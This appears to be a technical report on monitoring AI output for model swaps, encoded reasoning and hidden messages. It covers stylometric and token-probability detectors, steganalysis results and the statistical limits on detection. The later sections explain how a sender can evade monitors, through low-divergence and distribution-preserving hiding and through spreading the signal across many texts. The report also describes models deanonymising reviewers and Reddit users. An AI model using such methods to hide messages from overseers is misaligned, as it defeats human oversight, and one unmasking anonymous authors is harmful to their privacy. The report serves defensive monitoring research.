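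It is less clear what the trace of editing consists of. The paper's main text reports a steep fall in the share of content words, with an effect size of −3.10 (the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes). In the appendix, which breaks the same measure down by type of edit and by domain, the effect sizes range from −0.56 to +1.04 and are mostly positive. Those figures can't average to −3.10, so the claim about content words is best set aside unless the discrepancy can be explained. The classifier results don't depend on that claim.

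EditLens, a neural detector that processes the raw text, was much better at finding edits. Its stronger version detected 91.2% of edited texts at the same 5% false-positive rate, but it was worse than the 14 features at telling edited text from generated text, with an AUROC of 0.85. Part of its advantage in finding edits may come from particular words. "Notably" was 27 times as frequent in edited text as in human text, and "consequently" 21 times, but none of the 14 features counts individual words. A structural monitor could easily count them, so the gap may be due more to the choice of features than to a need to understand the text.

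### Naming the model that wrote a text

Distinguishing one model from another is closer to what an operator needs when checking whether a model has been replaced. The classifiers of Sun and colleagues did this very well, but they had thousands of examples from each of five candidates. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *Frontier models need only one text*. They gave current language models a single text, with no list of candidates, examples or web access, and asked which model had written it. The 2,542 test texts were stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies.

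| Model naming the author | Right company, texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Right company, texts from eight others | Exact model, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The three largest companies have nearly perfect scores partly because the models named them so often. Fable 5.2 was right only 51% of the time when it answered "Anthropic" and only 39% when it answered "OpenAI", because it also gave these answers for many texts from smaller companies. It identified the exact version for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026, so this method would miss an unannounced switch from one recent version to the next. A monitor with samples from both versions could do better,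 at least where the versions' habits differ as much as GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 differ in their use of em dashes.

These language models are semantic monitors, but many of the clues in their explanations are structural. They associated GPT with curly quotation marks and a missing comma before the final "and" in a list, Gemini with a mixture of curly and straight quotation marks, and Claude with spaces around dashes. Other clues, such as Claude's dry wit or Gemini's invented sources, require reading for meaning.

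Some newer models write so much like another company's models that the detectors confuse them. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each attributed at least 89% of texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. Fable 5.2 had correctly traced 93% of texts by an earlier model, Kimi K2.5, to Moonshot. Most texts by Grok 4.7, Qwen3.8 Max and two MiniMax models were attributed to GPT. Desai and colleagues consider this consistent with distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic has accused both Moonshot and Zhipu of distilling Claude.

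A simpler explanation is that the detectors name a famous company whenever a style is unfamiliar. That seems to account for most of the texts by other downloadable models that the detectors attributed to Claude, since the detectors' explanations for those texts mention few of Claude's distinctive traits. Their explanations for texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 mention many more, including the dry wit. Desai and colleagues also ran a separate stylometric analysis and found the same shifts even after removing a dense style common to recent models. These results make a real resemblance likely, but they don't prove what caused it.

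The resemblance is a problem for monitoring, whatever caused it. If someone replaced Claude with a model that had learned to write like Claude, a style monitor might not detect the change. Conversely, if an operator ran Kimi K3 and checked its output with one of these detectors, the detector would probably attribute the output to Claude, and the operator might wrongly conclude that someone had swapped the model.

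Semantic monitors have also become very good at the task Shan and colleagues gave their classifier. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of fully generated texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written English texts. The two studies used different texts, so their figures are not directly comparable, but they give no evidence that style features catch generated text that a strong semantic monitor would miss. The main advantage of style features is that they cost little, whereas GPT-6.1 Sol, which performed about as well as Carbon, cost $27 per 1,000 documents.

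### Identifying people, and how much of it is style

Desai and colleagues also asked the models to name human authors. Fable 5.2 correctly named the writer of 55% of 15,136 anonymous peer reviews from ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference whose organisers had never published the reviews or the reviewers' names. The model also identified the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments. When it reported a confidence of at least 25%, it was right 87% of the time. It did far better with people whose writing it had probably seen often in training.

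It is hard to tell how much of this success comes from style. In an experiment with 34 recent papers on language technology, Opus 5.5 received five keywords on each paper's topic and was asked for two researchers who work on it. It named one of the paper's authors in 12% of cases. The figure rose to 53% with the title and abstract, and to 76% with the full text and a direct question about who wrote it. Style may explain some of the last increase, but a full paper also contains more content, including references to the authors' earlier work. Such references can help a model identify the writer. In a set of public peer reviews, Fable 5.2 named 80% of reviewers who cited their own work and 17% of those who did not.

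The models' explanations also suggest that they relied on content. On the conference reviews, Fable 5.2 was right more often when its explanation mentioned prior work or technical reasoning, and less often when it mentioned form and layout. This is weak evidence, because a model's account of its reasoning may not match what determined its answer. Still, a monitor limited to function words and grammar would probably have much lower success rates than these.

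### From an unusual style to a suspect output

All these experiments tested ways to identify who or what wrote a text. None involved hidden messages or encoded reasoning, so their accuracy figures don't apply to detecting either. Style counts might help in obvious cases. Function words make up roughly half of ordinary English prose, but a line of code words such as "overshadow marinade vantage illusion" contains none. A model that usually writes "on" but encodes random bits by choosing between "on" and "upon" would use "upon" far more often than normal. These examples don't show whether such counts would expose a more careful scheme.

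Even when style changes, the reason is often harmless. In the study by Shan and colleagues, the most useful features for recognising generated text depended on the domain. The share of content words mattered most for Reddit answers and WikiHow guides, but hardly at all for stories. The researchers ranked the 14 features by usefulness in each test condition and compared the rankings. The median correlation was only 0.43, and one pair of conditions had a correlation of −0.55, so features that ranked high in one tended to rank low in the other. A monitor tuned to one kind of text can therefore rely on the wrong features in another.

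A user's request can change the same features. Some of the Reddit prompts asked for an answer in the voice of a ten-year-old with a limited vocabulary who might make grammatical mistakes. A model that follows this instruction will look abnormal by almost any measure of style. Ordinary editing requests also affect entropy, one of the two main features of the footprint. Requests to make a text more concise lowered its entropy (effect size −0.61), and requests for more detail raised it (+0.47).

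Even a moderate shift in a feature can cause many false alarms. Suppose the feature follows a normal distribution and a monitor flags the highest 5% of clean answers. If a harmless kind of request raises the feature's average by one standard deviation, the monitor will flag 26% of the clean answers to that request. A rise of two standard deviations would bring that to 64%.

As with formatting, a baseline that matches the model version and the kind of request reduces these errors. Finding that a summary is unusual among the same model's summaries of loan applications is much better evidence than finding that a text is unusual in general, although it still doesn't show what caused the difference. Narrow comparisons need many baselines, each with enough text to be reliable. An operator with one high-volume task can probably manage this, but it would be much harder for a general chat service,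 where users can ask for any style.

Authors can also disguise their style, which makes them considerably harder to identify. When Desai and colleagues tested Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon on a set of private peer reviews, the models named about 41% of the authors from the original texts and about 15% from disguised versions. Well-known fiction writers remained much easier to identify. Of 34 stories by writers whom Opus 5.5 rated as very familiar, it attributed 32 correctly before the disguise and 27.5 on average afterwards. The disguise was meant to preserve content, and Desai and colleagues attribute the remaining risk of identification to clues in that content. A structural monitor discards those clues by design, so it would probably lose more accuracy than these models did.

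## Token probabilities and detectors of hidden messages

Stylometry counts every "upon" the same way, although the word is almost certain after "Once" at the start of a fairy tale and surprising in a recipe. A language model can measure this difference because it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. These probabilities are useful for detecting steganographic messages, since many methods hide a message by changing how tokens are chosen. Research on such detectors has focused on hidden messages, not on encoded reasoning or behaviour shifts.

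### Measuring how predictable a text is

Suppose that a model has written "The train leaves at" and that only four tokens could follow.

| Next token | Probability | Surprisal (bits) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| noon | 0.6 | 0.74 | 1 |
| dawn | 0.2 | 2.32 | 2 |
| dusk | 0.1 | 3.32 | 3 (tied) |
| midnight | 0.1 | 3.32 | 3 (tied) |

The surprisal of a token with probability $p$ is $-\log_2 p$. It is zero for a token certain to appear, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. A token's rank is its position when the model's possible next tokens are sorted from most to least probable. Rank is a cruder measure, because the second-ranked token could have a probability of 0.45 or 0.02.

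The entropy of the model's options is the expected surprisal of the next token before the model chooses it, which is about 1.57 bits here. The formula is the same as for the entropy of a text's vocabulary, but it uses the probabilities of the possible next tokens instead of each word's share of the text.

Perplexity turns the average surprisal of a whole text into a single number. If the $N$ tokens of a text have surprisals $s_1$ to $s_N$, in bits, then

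$$\text{PPL} = 2^{(s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_N)/N}$$

A perplexity of 4 means the text was as hard to predict as a series of choices among four equally likely tokens. Two texts with the same perplexity can still differ considerably. Surprisals of 2, 2, 2 and 2 bits give a perplexity of 4, and so do surprisals of 0, 4, 0 and 4 bits. Monitors therefore often record the variance of the surprisals as well. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, which is 0 for the first text and 4 for the second.

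A monitor obtains token probabilities by running the finished text through a language model. At each position, the model uses the preceding text to calculate a probability for every possible next token, and the monitor looks up the probability of the token that actually followed. The model doesn't have to generate anything, so it can process all the positions in one pass.

Using entropy also reduces the need for a separate baseline for each kind of request, which style counts require. A poem has a higher perplexity than a form letter even if neither hides anything. But when a model samples normally, the average surprisal of its tokens is close to the average entropy of the distributions they were drawn from, whatever the subject. A monitor can therefore subtract the entropy from the surprisal at each position and check whether the differences average roughly zero.

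### How one hidden bit changes the odds

Suppose that a sender and a receiver agree that "noon" and "dusk" mean 0, while "dawn" and "midnight" mean 1. The payload is encrypted, so its bits behave like coin tosses. The next bit determines which pair the sender must use, and the sender then picks one of the two words in proportion to the model's probabilities. Normally the model would choose the first pair 70% of the time. The hidden bit reduces this to 50%, which changes the odds of every token:

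| Next token | Normal probability | Probability with a hidden bit |
|---|---|---|
| noon | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| dawn | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| dusk | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| midnight | 0.10 | 0.17 |

Under the original model, the mean surprisal rises from 1.57 to 1.88 bits, because "dawn" and "midnight" now appear too often. The KL divergence measures the whole change in the distribution. If $p_i$ are the normal probabilities and $q_i$ the altered ones, it is

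$$D(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_i q_i \log_2 \frac{q_i}{p_i} \approx 0.13 \text{ bits}$$

A monitor can infer almost nothing from one token, since all four words are possible in clean text, but the difference accumulates over many tokens. If every choice in a text had these odds, a monitor that used only the mean surprisal and accepted a false-positive rate of 5% would catch roughly a third of stegotexts with 20 tokens and 90% of those with 100. Real text is harder to judge, because the odds differ at most positions and some positions allow hardly any choice.

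If the two groups had equal total probability, a random bit would choose each as often as the model does, and the divergence would be zero. These four tokens can't be split equally. The closest split puts "noon" in one group (60%) and the other three tokens in the second (40%), which leaves a divergence of 0.03 bits. *Provably Secure Generative Linguistic Steganography* (2021) introduced adaptive dynamic grouping, which searches for groups whose probabilities are as nearly equal as possible. Yan and colleagues still classify it as a method that alters the model's distribution. Some later methods leave the distribution unchanged.

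### Which model should do the scoring

These calculations assume that the monitor knows the model's true probabilities. An operator can closely approximate them by running a copy of the model with the original prompt and the same sampling settings. If those settings allow only the 50 most probable tokens at each step, a token that ranks 900th is strong evidence that it did not come from normal sampling.

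Reconstructing token probabilities exactly is difficult, however. Yan and colleagues list two unsolved engineering problems: the same text can split into tokens in more than one way, and repeated runs of a model don't always produce identical numbers. They discuss these as problems for a receiver decoding a message, but a monitor that recalculates probabilities faces them too.

Someone without access to the model has to score its output with a different one, as Dimgba and Williams did, and this weakens the signal. If the scoring model gives the four tokens probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, it assigns clean text a mean surprisal of 1.70 bits and stegotext 1.87, so the gap shrinks from 0.31 bits to 0.16. Differences between the two models also add noise. Access can matter even more when the hiding happens inside the model. *Language Models can Learn High-Capacity Secure Steganography*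 describes an experiment in which a classifier that used only text features reached an AUROC of 0.62, while one that used the model's complete output scores reached 1.00.

If a model has learned to mention goblins or write in code words, an identical copy will also assign high probability to such text. To detect these habits, the operator would have to score the text with an earlier version of the model that lacks them.

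### When fluent text gives itself away

A cautious sender might avoid unusual words, for example by using only "noon" for 0 and "dawn" for 1 in the train example. The mean surprisal would then be 1.53 bits, slightly lower than in clean text, and a reader would see only ordinary words. But the KL divergence would be 0.53 bits, about four times as high as with the two pairs, because the text would be too regular. The standard deviation of its surprisal would fall from 1.07 bits to 0.79, and "dusk" and "midnight" would never appear. Clean text would avoid both words 20 times in a row only about 1% of the time.

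Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *VAE-Stega*, identified this conflict between looking natural to readers and being statistically normal. Human writing contains many words that a language model considers improbable, so a hiding method that sticks to the most probable words produces text that reads smoothly but differs statistically from human writing.

In *Towards Next-Generation Steganalysis*, for example, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on news, movie texts and tweets. They then hid messages in the models' output with three methods: Huffman coding, arithmetic coding and adaptive dynamic grouping. Huffman coding gives more probable tokens shorter codes, usually after discarding improbable tokens. Arithmetic coding divides a range of numbers among the tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so it follows the model more closely. For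 each method, the researchers trained small neural networks to separate stegotexts from human-written sentences. They also list results for ChatGPT, which received 32 labelled examples and then judged new sentences. The table gives the figures for news, where guessing would score 50%.

| News sentences | Perplexity | Accuracy of a small recurrent network | Accuracy of ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 254 | – | – |
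| Huffman coding | 110 | 79.1% | 59.3% |
| Arithmetic coding | 242 | 70.9% | 66.3% |
| Adaptive dynamic grouping | 249 | 70.2% | 67.3% |

The Huffman text had less than half the perplexity of human news, so by this measure it was the most fluent. But Huffman text was also the easiest for all seven small networks to detect, on all three kinds of text. ChatGPT did worst on Huffman text in every case, though on movie texts the difference was under one percentage point. This is fairly direct evidence that statistics can reveal messages that a model reading the text tends to miss. The ChatGPT version tested dates from 2023, and a current model might do much better.

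Perplexity figures are comparable only if they come from the same model and method. The same paper's table gives the human movie texts a perplexity of 254, but a later passage gives 1,060. Comparing figures within the table is therefore more informative than any single number.

Hiding more information can make a text statistically more normal. *Zero-shot Generative Linguistic Steganography* (Lin, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested RNN-Stega, an earlier hiding method, on movie reviews. As the hiding rate rose from 2.0 to 3.4 bits per word, the text became less fluent, with perplexity increasing from 10.2 to 17.0. But its Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric relative of KL divergence) from real reviews fell from 0.30 to 0.23. With more bits to hide, the method had to use a wider range of words, as people do.

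Taken too far, this produces text that passes statistical tests but reads badly. Lin and colleagues report that detection accuracy was close to 50% for some methods that produced extremely poor text. One stegotext in their study reads "Richian is condemned to discover the facts that blackmails people through them." A semantic monitor could reasonably flag such a sentence, even without detecting a hidden message.

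As Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) explain in *Dynamically Allocated Interval-Based Generative Linguistic Steganography with Roulette Wheel*, many schemes list candidate tokens and give each one the same chance of being chosen. Improbable candidates then appear too often, which lowers the quality of the text and makes it easier to detect. Huffman coding is less crude, but a token with a three-bit code still appears one time in eight, whatever probability the model gave it. Dai and Cai (2019), in *Towards Near-imperceptible Steganographic Text*, showed that several earlier systems were hard to detect only if fluent text had certain statistical properties, an assumption their designers had not stated.

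The conflict between satisfying a reader and passing a statistical test is much weaker when the reference distribution comes from the model instead of from people. Ordinary model output is already fluent, so a sender who follows the model's probabilities closely can do both. In *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* (2025), texts carrying hidden messages had about the same perplexity as ordinary samples from the model. The paper also cites evidence that pushing perplexity as low as possible leads to bland or repetitive text. A monitor therefore has as much reason to suspect unusually low perplexity as unusually high perplexity.

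### From simple statistics to trained networks

Using predictability to detect hidden messages is older than modern language models. *Applying statistical methods to text steganography* (Nechta and Fionov, 2011) describes a detector that Meng and colleagues published in 2008. It calculated an entropy-like score for the words in a text and the variance of that score, then passed both to a standard classifier. Against NiceText, a program that turned secret data into imitation English, the detector was more than 99% accurate on texts over 400 bytes (roughly 70 words) and more than 85% accurate on single sentences.

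Another detector from that period used an ordinary compression program instead of language statistics. It added the suspect text to a clean sample and to a sample of stegotext, then compressed both. If the suspect text increased the compressed size of the stegotext sample less than that of the clean sample, it probably came from the same source as the stegotext. The method was 99.98% accurate on texts over 400 bytes from a program called Texto.

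These are historical results against weak hiding programs. Nechta and Fionov point out that such programs usually produced meaningless text, which would have made any reader suspicious. The statistical tests were valuable because nobody could read all the messages on a network. Another detector came closer to reading for meaning by looking for synonyms that didn't suit their context. It did much worse, although it was tested on a different hiding method. It flagged 38.6% of clean texts and missed 15.1% of texts with hidden messages.

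As hiding methods improved, researchers stopped choosing the statistics themselves and trained neural networks to find them. A typical network learns from thousands of texts labelled as cover texts or stegotexts. It converts each word into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for words with similar uses, and combines the vectors into a probability that the text contains a hidden message.

A recurrent network processes the words in order and keeps a running summary, so it can detect when a word fits badly with something much earlier in the sentence. A convolutional network slides windows of several widths along the sentence and responds to unusual short combinations of words. *Deep Learning for Steganalysis of Diverse Data Types* (2023) describes how a further layer condenses these responses so that the network can handle sentences of any length. A graph network represents words as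 points and links related ones, such as a verb and its subject. Each point then receives information from the points linked to it, which connects words that are grammatically related but far apart.

*State-of-the-art Advances of Deep-learning Linguistic Steganalysis Research* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) collected results for many of these networks. The table shows two of them on movie texts, for RNN-Stega and a method Fang and colleagues published in 2017.

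| Detector | RNN-Stega, 1 bit per word | RNN-Stega, 3 bits per word | Fang's method, 1 bit per word | Fang's method, 3 bits per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 95.3% | 90.3% | 91.0% | 97.3% |
| Graph network | 95.4% | 92.1% | 85.9% | 96.7% |

Hiding more bits in each word makes Fang's method easier to detect but not RNN-Stega, probably because the two methods choose words differently. Fang's method divides the vocabulary into groups, two for one bit and eight for three, and the next word has to come from the group that matches the message. With eight groups, the right one often contains no good word. This version of RNN-Stega picks from a list of the most probable words, with two candidates for one bit and eight for three. At one bit per word, it therefore has the same weakness as the sender who uses only "noon" and "dawn". A detector's accuracy at one hiding rate is a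 poor guide to its accuracy at another unless one knows how the hiding method works.

### Detectors built on large models

More recent detectors start from a language model already trained on large amounts of text. SeSy, published in 2022, uses such a model to capture meaning and a graph attention network to analyse sentence structure. The network learns how much weight to give each link in that structure.

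Bai and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, to answer in words whether a sentence was steganographic. On movie texts with arithmetic coding, its accuracy was 52.5% before fine-tuning, little better than guessing, and 89.4% after. The best of the small networks reached 74.4%. Llama-7B's accuracy after fine-tuning was below 80% for sentences of fewer than 10 tokens and at least 90% for those of more than 20, which is unsurprising because very short texts contain little evidence.

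*Linguistic Steganalysis via LLMs* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares several generations of detectors, including SeSy and the Llama detector by Bai and colleagues, which the paper calls GS-Llama. The researchers' own detector, LSGC, also uses a Llama model, and one version replaces the written answer with a simple classification layer, which halves the training time. They tested all the detectors on two hiding methods, VAE-Stega at 5 bits per word, which uses a small neural network, and LLsM at about 1 or 2 bits per word, which uses a large language model. Each of the twelve datasets had 1,000 cover texts and 1,000 stegotexts, and the researchers retrained every detector for each dataset.

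| Detector | VAE-Stega, movie texts with arithmetic coding | LLsM, range over six settings |
|---|---|---|
| FCN (small network, 2019) | 57.6% | 51.4–59.5% |
| R-BiLSTM-C (recurrent and convolutional, 2019) | 64.5% | 61.1–68.7% |
| SeSy (meaning and syntax, 2022) | 92.5% | 64.3–73.9% |
| GS-Llama (2024) | 92.6% | 63.6–74.3% |
| LSGC, classification version (2024) | 97.4% | 69.4–83.3% |

Detectors with a pretrained language model were far better than the older networks at detecting VAE-Stega, but much of that advantage disappeared on text from a large language model. There, SeSy could misclassify more than a third of the texts, even though it had trained on examples of the same method and setting. The lower hiding rate may explain part of the drop. Both hiding methods are also old, so these scores are a poor guide to what today's detectors or senders could achieve.

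### Does grammar help, or only meaning?

Trained detectors receive the words themselves, and word vectors represent meaning as well as grammar, so these detectors are not purely structural monitors. Their accuracy therefore can't show how well a monitor would do without using meaning.

The results for SeSy give a rough idea of how much analysing grammar helps. Tang and colleagues also tested a detector by Zou and colleagues, which uses BERT, a pretrained model from Google, but doesn't analyse sentence structure with a graph. SeSy was more accurate on all six VAE-Stega datasets, by 0.2 to 5.1 percentage points. On the six LLsM datasets, it was more accurate on three and less accurate on three. Analysing syntax may therefore help detect clumsier stegotext but add little for text from a large model. The evidence is weak, because the detectors differ in other ways and each test set had only about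 400 texts, so differences of a point or two could easily be due to chance.

Lin and colleagues compared two older networks, which they describe as syntactic detectors, with one based on BERT, which they describe as semantic. They tested all three at about 2.5 bits per word. On text from RNN-Stega, the syntactic detectors were 94.0% and 93.9% accurate and the semantic one 96.5%. On text from a method that uses GPT-2, the syntactic detectors were 84.6% and 86.2% accurate and the semantic one 92.3%. The comparison may simply show that a larger, better-trained network is more accurate, not that meaning matters more as stegotext improves. The "syntactic" networks also process whole words, and BERT learned a great deal about grammar from its pretraining.

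A cleaner experiment would train the same network twice, once on full sentences and once on the same sentences with the content words replaced by asterisks, as in Stamatatos's text distortion. If accuracy barely fell, the grammar and function words would contain most of the evidence. Token probabilities would still be a complication. A model needs to process a sentence's meaning to predict its next word, so even a monitor that keeps only those probabilities depends indirectly on what the text is about.

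### Unfamiliar subjects and unfamiliar methods

Laboratory tests usually take the training and test texts from the same source. An operator can't assume that the texts it monitors will resemble the training texts, because a chat service receives questions on all kinds of subjects and a sender won't reveal the hiding method in advance.

Bai and colleagues tried to build one Llama detector for general use. They trained it on movie texts with arithmetic coding, tweets with Huffman coding, and human-written movie texts and tweets, then tested it on three collections that were not in its training data. The table shows its results for arithmetic coding.

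| Test collection | Stegotexts caught | Clean texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Aclimdb (movie reviews) | 92.0% | 3.3% |
| News | 74.4% | 12.4% |
| Commonsense | 71.0% | 22.5% |

The detector worked well on movie reviews, which resemble part of its training data. On the Commonsense collection, it flagged nearly seven times as many clean texts and missed more stegotexts. A false-positive rate measured on movie reviews would therefore badly mislead an operator about the other collections. Some decline was probably unavoidable, since even the best small network trained on Commonsense itself was only 60.3% accurate. News gives a fairer estimate of how much unfamiliar text reduces accuracy. A Llama detector trained on news with arithmetic coding reached 87.6% accuracy, compared with 81.0% for the general detector.

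Changing the hiding method sometimes mattered less than changing the texts' topic. The Llama detector performed almost as well when switched between arithmetic coding and adaptive dynamic grouping, which leave similar traces. Variety within one method can still lower accuracy. When Tang and colleagues mixed texts from all six LLsM settings, SeSy's accuracy fell to 60.5%, lower than on any single setting, and LSGC's fell to 67.9%. The detectors seem to have relied partly on details specific to one setting.

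Test results for hiding methods also vary with subject matter. *TI-StegoAlign* (2026) reports that its method reduced detectors' average accuracy by 9.4 percentage points more than the best alternative on movie texts, but by only 0.7 points more on tweets. The improvement also depended on the detector.

Detectors have fallen behind the hiding methods they are meant to catch. Yan and colleagues reviewed 60 detectors and list only five that can use large language models, whereas most methods that generate stegotext can. The five detectors that researchers most often use to test new hiding methods date from 2019 and 2020. A new method that is said to evade steganalysis may therefore evade only small networks that are six or seven years old. Yan and colleagues list unrealistic security evaluations among the field's open problems.

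### Telling human from machine is a different task

Most of these experiments have a more basic weakness. The clean examples often come from people and the stegotexts from a model, so a detector can succeed by recognising machine-written text without finding any trace of the message.

Shen, Ji and Han (2020), in *Near-imperceptible Neural Linguistic Steganography via Self-Adjusting Arithmetic Coding*, and Yan and Murawaki (2026), in *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding*, separate the two effects with an inequality:

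$$d(\text{human}, \text{stego}) \le d(\text{human}, \text{model}) + d(\text{model}, \text{stego})$$

Here $d$ is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. The first term on the right depends on how well the model imitates people, and the second depends on what the hiding method adds. For the two pairs of words in the train example, the second term is 0.2.

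The inequality sets only an upper limit, and a hidden message can even bring a text closer to human writing. Suppose that people would write "noon" and "dawn" 30% of the time each, and "dusk" and "midnight" 20% each. The distance from human text is then 0.30 for the model's normal output but only 0.16 for its output with the hidden bit. A detector trained to look for departures from human writing would rate the clean output as more suspicious than the stegotext.

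A result by Bai and colleagues suggests how large this effect can be. Their general detector was still 85.4% accurate on movie texts when tested against Discop, a method that keeps the model's own probabilities unchanged. Most of that success is probably due to the use of human-written covers, since Discop adds nothing to the statistics of ordinary model output. The detector was 94.1% accurate for arithmetic coding on the same kind of text, so most of that score may also come from recognising machine-written text.

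Yan and Murawaki obtained a very different result with another method that preserves the model's probabilities. According to a summary by Lantern, a project that builds tools against internet censorship, fine-tuned detectors based on BERT and its successor RoBERTa were 47.8% to 50.6% accurate at distinguishing texts with hidden messages from clean texts. Human judges did no better. The most likely explanation for the gap between these figures and 85.4% is the choice of clean text.

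Telling human text from machine text is easier than finding hidden messages, and detectors for it transfer better to new material. In *Your Large Language Models are Leaving Fingerprints*, McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues found that simple classifiers could do it reliably on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of text, using only short sequences of words and parts of speech. *RepreGuard* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports an average AUROC of 0.95 across familiar and unfamiliar text for a detector that uses a model's internal representations. Neither result is evidence that a detector could find a hidden message in a chatbot's output, where every clean answer is also machine-written.

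An operator can train a detector for that task by running known hiding methods on the chatbot's own model and using the model's ordinary answers as the clean examples.

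## The statistical limit on detecting hidden messages

Even a detector trained with clean examples from the right model can fail if the hiding method barely changes the model's output. In that case, no detector can catch many stegotexts without also flagging many clean texts. This limit applies to both structural and semantic monitors, and better features or more training data cannot overcome it.

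### How much any detector can catch

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the warden's task as a hypothesis test. The warden has to decide whether a text came from the distribution of cover texts, $P_C$, or from the distribution of stegotexts, $P_S$. Let $\alpha$ be the warden's false-positive rate and $\beta$ the share of stegotexts that the warden misses. Cachin measures a hiding method's security by the KL divergence from cover texts to stegotexts, and a method with zero divergence is perfectly secure. The divergence also limits the two error rates:

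$$\alpha\log_2\frac{\alpha}{1-\beta}+(1-\alpha)\log_2\frac{1-\alpha}{\beta}\;\le\;D(P_C\,\|\,P_S)$$

The left-hand side, the binary relative entropy, is the KL divergence between the warden's verdicts on clean texts and those on stegotexts. The warden bases each verdict on the text alone, so the verdicts cannot differ more than the texts do.

Suppose the divergence is 0.01 bits per text and the operator accepts no false positives. With $\alpha = 0$, the bound becomes $\beta \ge 2^{-0.01} = 0.993$, so the monitor must miss at least 99.3% of stegotexts. If the operator accepts a false-positive rate of 5%, the monitor can catch at most 8% of stegotexts, which is little better than the 5% it would catch by flagging texts at random.

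A monitor can do better by judging many texts from the same sender together, because the divergences of independent texts add up.

| Texts judged together | Total divergence | Most it can catch, no false alarms | Most it can catch, 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 bits | 0.7% | 8% |
| 10 | 0.1 bits | 7% | 17% |
| 100 | 1 bit | 50% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 10 bits | 99.9% | 99.9% |

An operator who collects many texts over time may therefore catch a sender whose individual texts all look normal. A sender who expects this can make each text harder to detect. To keep the total at 0.01 bits over 1,000 texts, the sender would have to limit each text to 0.00001 bits.

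These figures are upper limits, and a real detector may do much worse. A detector with no false alarms can flag only texts that the model would never write. If a hiding method puts a token the model never writes into one text in 145 and leaves the rest normal, the divergence is 0.01 bits, and a monitor that looks for this token catches the full 0.7%. The same divergence could also come from making some common words slightly more frequent. A monitor with no false alarms would then catch nothing, because every stegotext could also be a clean text.

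Ignoring meaning cannot raise the limit on detection. For example, reducing texts to word counts never increases the divergence between two distributions of texts. A structural monitor can still outperform a semantic one if it uses evidence that the semantic monitor does not use.

### Detectors with limited computing power

Cachin's bound holds even for a warden with unlimited computing power. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002), in *Provably Secure Steganography*, proposed a definition that considers only detectors with a feasible running time. A hiding method is secure in this sense if every such detector $A$ satisfies

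$$\left|\Pr[A \text{ flags a stegotext}] - \Pr[A \text{ flags a clean text}]\right| < \text{negl}(\lambda)$$

Here $\lambda$ is usually the length of the secret key, and $\text{negl}(\lambda)$ is a quantity that shrinks faster than $1/\lambda$, $1/\lambda^2$ or any other fixed power of $1/\lambda$ as the key gets longer.

The two definitions differ most clearly when a sender uses a short key to generate a long series of seemingly random numbers. If the key is 128 bits long, a warden with unlimited computing power could try every key and check whether any reveals a sensible message. At a trillion keys per second, this would take about 10¹⁹ years. The search counts as a possible attack under Cachin's definition but not under the computational one.

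Hopper and colleagues proved that secure hiding is possible in this sense if one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. In the journal version of the paper, they show that one-way functions are also necessary, as is the ability to sample from the source of cover texts. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them.

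In practice, even methods with a proof of zero divergence usually offer only computational security. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding*, for example, proves zero divergence for uniformly random numbers, but its method draws them from a pseudo-random generator that sender and receiver seed with a shared key. If the generator is sound, no practical monitor could exploit the difference between its output and truly random numbers.

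### Hiding a message without changing the distribution

Perfectly secure steganography relies on couplings. A coupling links two random quantities without changing how either behaves on its own. Suppose that one person tosses a secret coin and everyone can see a second, public coin:

| Result | Independent coins | Coupled coins |
|---|---|---|
| Both heads | 25% | 50% |
| Secret heads, public tails | 25% | 0% |
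| Secret tails, public heads | 25% | 0% |
| Both tails | 25% | 50% |

The public coin lands heads half the time in both columns, so someone who sees only that coin can never tell whether the two coins are coupled. But anyone who knows they are coupled can read the secret coin from the public one.

In steganography, the encrypted payload corresponds to the secret coin and the model's text to the public coin. A warden who knows the hiding method but not the key gets only random-looking bits, whether they decode a stegotext or a clean text.

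*Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) restates two results by Schroeder de Witt and colleagues. A hiding procedure is perfectly secure if and only if it corresponds to a coupling, and the coupling with the lowest joint entropy carries the most information. In the table, the independent coins have a joint entropy of 2 bits, and seeing one doesn't help predict the other. The coupled coins have a joint entropy of 1 bit, so either coin can be determined from the other.

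Finding the best coupling exactly is computationally hard. According to *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling*, the best available algorithm comes within one bit of the lowest possible entropy, so the sender loses some capacity. Other methods avoid most of this loss. Yan and colleagues list four methods that leave the model's distribution unchanged, and the one based on range coding uses nearly all of the model's entropy to carry the payload. A sender therefore no longer has to give up much capacity to make a message statistically undetectable.

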